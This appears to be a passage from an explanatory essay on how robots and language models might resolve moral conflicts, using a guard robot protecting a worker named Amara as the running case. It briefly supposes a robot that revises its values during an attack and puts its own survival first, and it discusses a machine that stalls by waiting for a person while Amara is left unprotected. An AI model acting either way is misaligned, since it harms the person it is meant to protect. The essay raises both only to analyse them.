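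One method for handling moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest average score across moral theories, weighting each theory by the probability that it is correct. The arithmetic is the same as for weighted scoring, so the robot shields Amara. The method treats moral doubt like other kinds of doubt. A 25% chance that an act is terribly wrong is a good reason to avoid it, even though it is probably fine.

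This method also depends on how each theory's scores are scaled, and the problem is worse when a theory gives extreme scores. If the other theories score options from 0 to 10, a theory with a probability of only 1% can outweigh them all by giving one option a score of 1,000, because 1% of 1,000 is 10.

Following the most credible theory avoids this. Self-defence doctrine has the highest probability, so the robot uses force. But this method ignores the 60% chance that the doctrine is wrong, and its result depends on how the designers divide up the theories. If they count stand-your-ground rules and duty-to-retreat rules as separate theories with 20% each, justice becomes the most credible theory and the robot shields Amara, even though nobody's moral beliefs have changed.

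In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its probability, then debate, bargain and vote. With 100 delegates, shielding wins head-to-head votes against force by 60 to 40 and against leaving by 75 to 25. The votes depend only on the order in which each theory ranks the options, so tripling the scores changes nothing. Changing the voting rule can change the outcome, because force wins with 40 votes if each delegate votes only for their first choice.

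Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose shielding would damage the robot more than using force would, and the delegates for self-preservation therefore prefer force to shielding. Force then beats shielding by 65 to 35, shielding beats leaving by 75 to 25, and leaving beats force by 60 to 40. Bargaining might settle the choice, but a program would need exact rules for it, and those rules would determine the result.

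### Drawing lots

The robot could also draw lots, with a 40% chance of using force, 35% of shielding and 25% of leaving. A lottery is fast, doesn't require a common scale for comparing value systems, and gives each system some influence.

That influence is a poor reason for a lottery. When a rescuer tosses a coin between two people, each has a claim and can complain if the rescuer ignores it. A value system can't complain, but Amara could, because this lottery would abandon her one time in four even though leaving ranks below shielding in two of the three systems. The lottery also considers only the top option in each system, so a compromise that came second in all of them would have no chance.

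Wang adds that a random draw breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its action, which partly releases the agent from accountability. A robot can't take much of the blame anyway, but its designers should still have to answer for making leaving one of the options in the draw.

A lottery is easier to defend after another method has removed the worse options and left a real tie.

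### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

All of these methods treat a close decision as either a narrow win or a tie. Chang thinks two options can also be "on a par". According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she wants people to stop assuming that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other.

*Hard Choices* argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. In its example, someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither better. If they were equally good, a spoonful of whipped cream that improved the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But the person may find that the cream improves the pie and still doesn't make it better than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good. The same can happen when someone has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

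This example is meant to show that a choice can be hard even when no information is missing, since the person eating is the authority on what tastes good to them. The small improvement makes it hard to describe the choice as an ordinary tie, though some philosophers still attribute the difficulty to ignorance or vague concepts.

Options on a par need different treatment from ties. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than plain pie. A robot that treated options on a par as interchangeable could swap the pie with cream for the sorbet, then the sorbet for plain pie, and end up with a worse dessert than it started with.

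A weighted total can't represent parity, because one option's total must be higher than the other's or equal to it. Removing options that are worse in every respect doesn't identify parity either. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Each is better in some respect, so neither is removed, but nobody finds the choice hard.

Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each of them morally permissible, and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. For the guard robot, this might look as follows:

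| Weights (self-defence, justice, self-preservation) | Force | Shield | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 5.15 | 6.00 | 4.70 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.80 | 6.00 | 4.20 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 6.45 | 6.00 | 3.70 |

All three sets rule out leaving, but they rank force and shielding differently. If better padding raised the score for shielding to 6.20, the rankings would still differ, so the two options aren't tied. At 6.50, shielding would rank first in all three sets.

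Using several sets of weights is probably the most useful of the proposed repairs, because the robot can act on whatever the sets agree about. Wang has not tested it and expects it to be slower and need more computation than a single total. The designers also have to decide which weights are permissible. No choice is hard if they allow only one set, but nearly every choice becomes hard if they allow too many.

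Philosophers disagree about what a machine should do when it faces a hard choice. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, would allow a coin toss if the machine is uncertain or can't compare the options, but not if they are on a par. She thinks people settle choices between options on a par by committing themselves to one. In an example from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend one's life with. Chang thinks machines can't make such commitments for us, and Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that fully autonomous robots lack this power. Chang concludes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her current project to redesign how AI systems handle such choices.

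Wang thinks a coin toss is fine when little is at stake, as in a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Waiting for a person to decide would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on one journey. The machine could also resolve the choice as a person might, by changing its own priorities. Wang knows of no technology that lets machines do this the way people do, and warns that it could make them less safe and harder to understand. A guard robot that revised its values during an attack might put its own survival first.

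If the guard robot waits beside Amara while an operator reads the alert, it protects her no more than if it had left, so it needs a default action until someone answers.

### How language models settle conflicts

Wang explains that developers of language models balance aims such as accuracy and harmlessness during training, using reward models that reduce them to a single number. The trade-off is already built into the model when it faces a conflict. Designers don't usually give the model a table of scores, and nobody can simply look up how much weight each aim carries.

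A model can still describe a choice as hard and explain what favours each side, but it might not treat the choice as hard when acting. In the kidney experiment described earlier, most models chose at random between two patients, while most people had a clear preference. Random answers might mean that a model rates the patients equally, is uncertain, or has no way to compare them.

Wang reviews recent tests of models' choices and finds none that distinguishes between these explanations. Measures of a model's uncertainty don't help, because an even split between two answers is consistent with every explanation. Researchers could use Chang's test, which slightly improves one option. A model that treated the original options as equal should then choose the improved one every time. If its answers stayed evenly split, researchers could rule out equality but not uncertainty.

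Wang also argues that a language model doesn't really make choices, because it predicts text and has no stake in the result. That objection matters less once the model controls something. If its output makes a robot drive away, Amara is just as badly off whether or not the output counts as a choice.

### Leaving the decision to people

People can make the decision before the robot meets the conflict. Townsend and colleagues propose that nurses, carers, patients and others affected agree on rules of the form "when A then B unless C", which the robot then carries out. To be fair, they should imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy themselves. The example is a care robot whose user refuses medicine:

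| Medicine | Rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | Give it and call for support at once | If it is not urgent, do so within two hours |
| Not critical, such as vitamins | Don't give it, and count the refusal | After ten refusals, call for support |

These rules let people use judgment that the robot lacks, and anyone can check them in advance. But Townsend and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee that the people writing the rules will think of every exception. Their own example seems to lack one, because the robot is supposed to give critical medicine even when the patient refuses it, and a competent adult may normally refuse even life-saving treatment. The rules are only an illustration, and interviews with the people concerned are still to come.

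If there is more time, people can decide case by case with a machine's help. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers across the United States. Sending organs farther gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it takes longer. The researchers identified the policies that were worse in every respect and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

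Some conflicts will be new to the robot. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of…* (2025) outlines how an agent should handle them. The agent should recognise that the conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for further relevant information, compare possible actions and choose one, then check whether the action resolves the conflict. The first step may be the hardest, because a robot that wrongly applies an old rule won't look any further.

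The warehouse staff could agree on a rule such as "when someone attacks a worker, shield the worker, and if the shield fails, use the least force that will stop the attack". This also comes close to what Chang wants, since people make the commitment and the robot only carries it out. She might object that committing to a general rule is not making a commitment about Amara, but nobody has time to make that commitment during the attack.

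Another reason to start with shielding is that the guard robot may have misread the scene. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that no robot will ever share our values completely, so designers should limit the harm that remains, be able to justify it to the people who bear it, and keep their assessment open to revision. If the man is a colleague pulling Amara away from a falling shelf, force could injure him badly. Shielding her could also do harm by getting in his way, so the robot should announce what it is doing and move aside if she tells it to.
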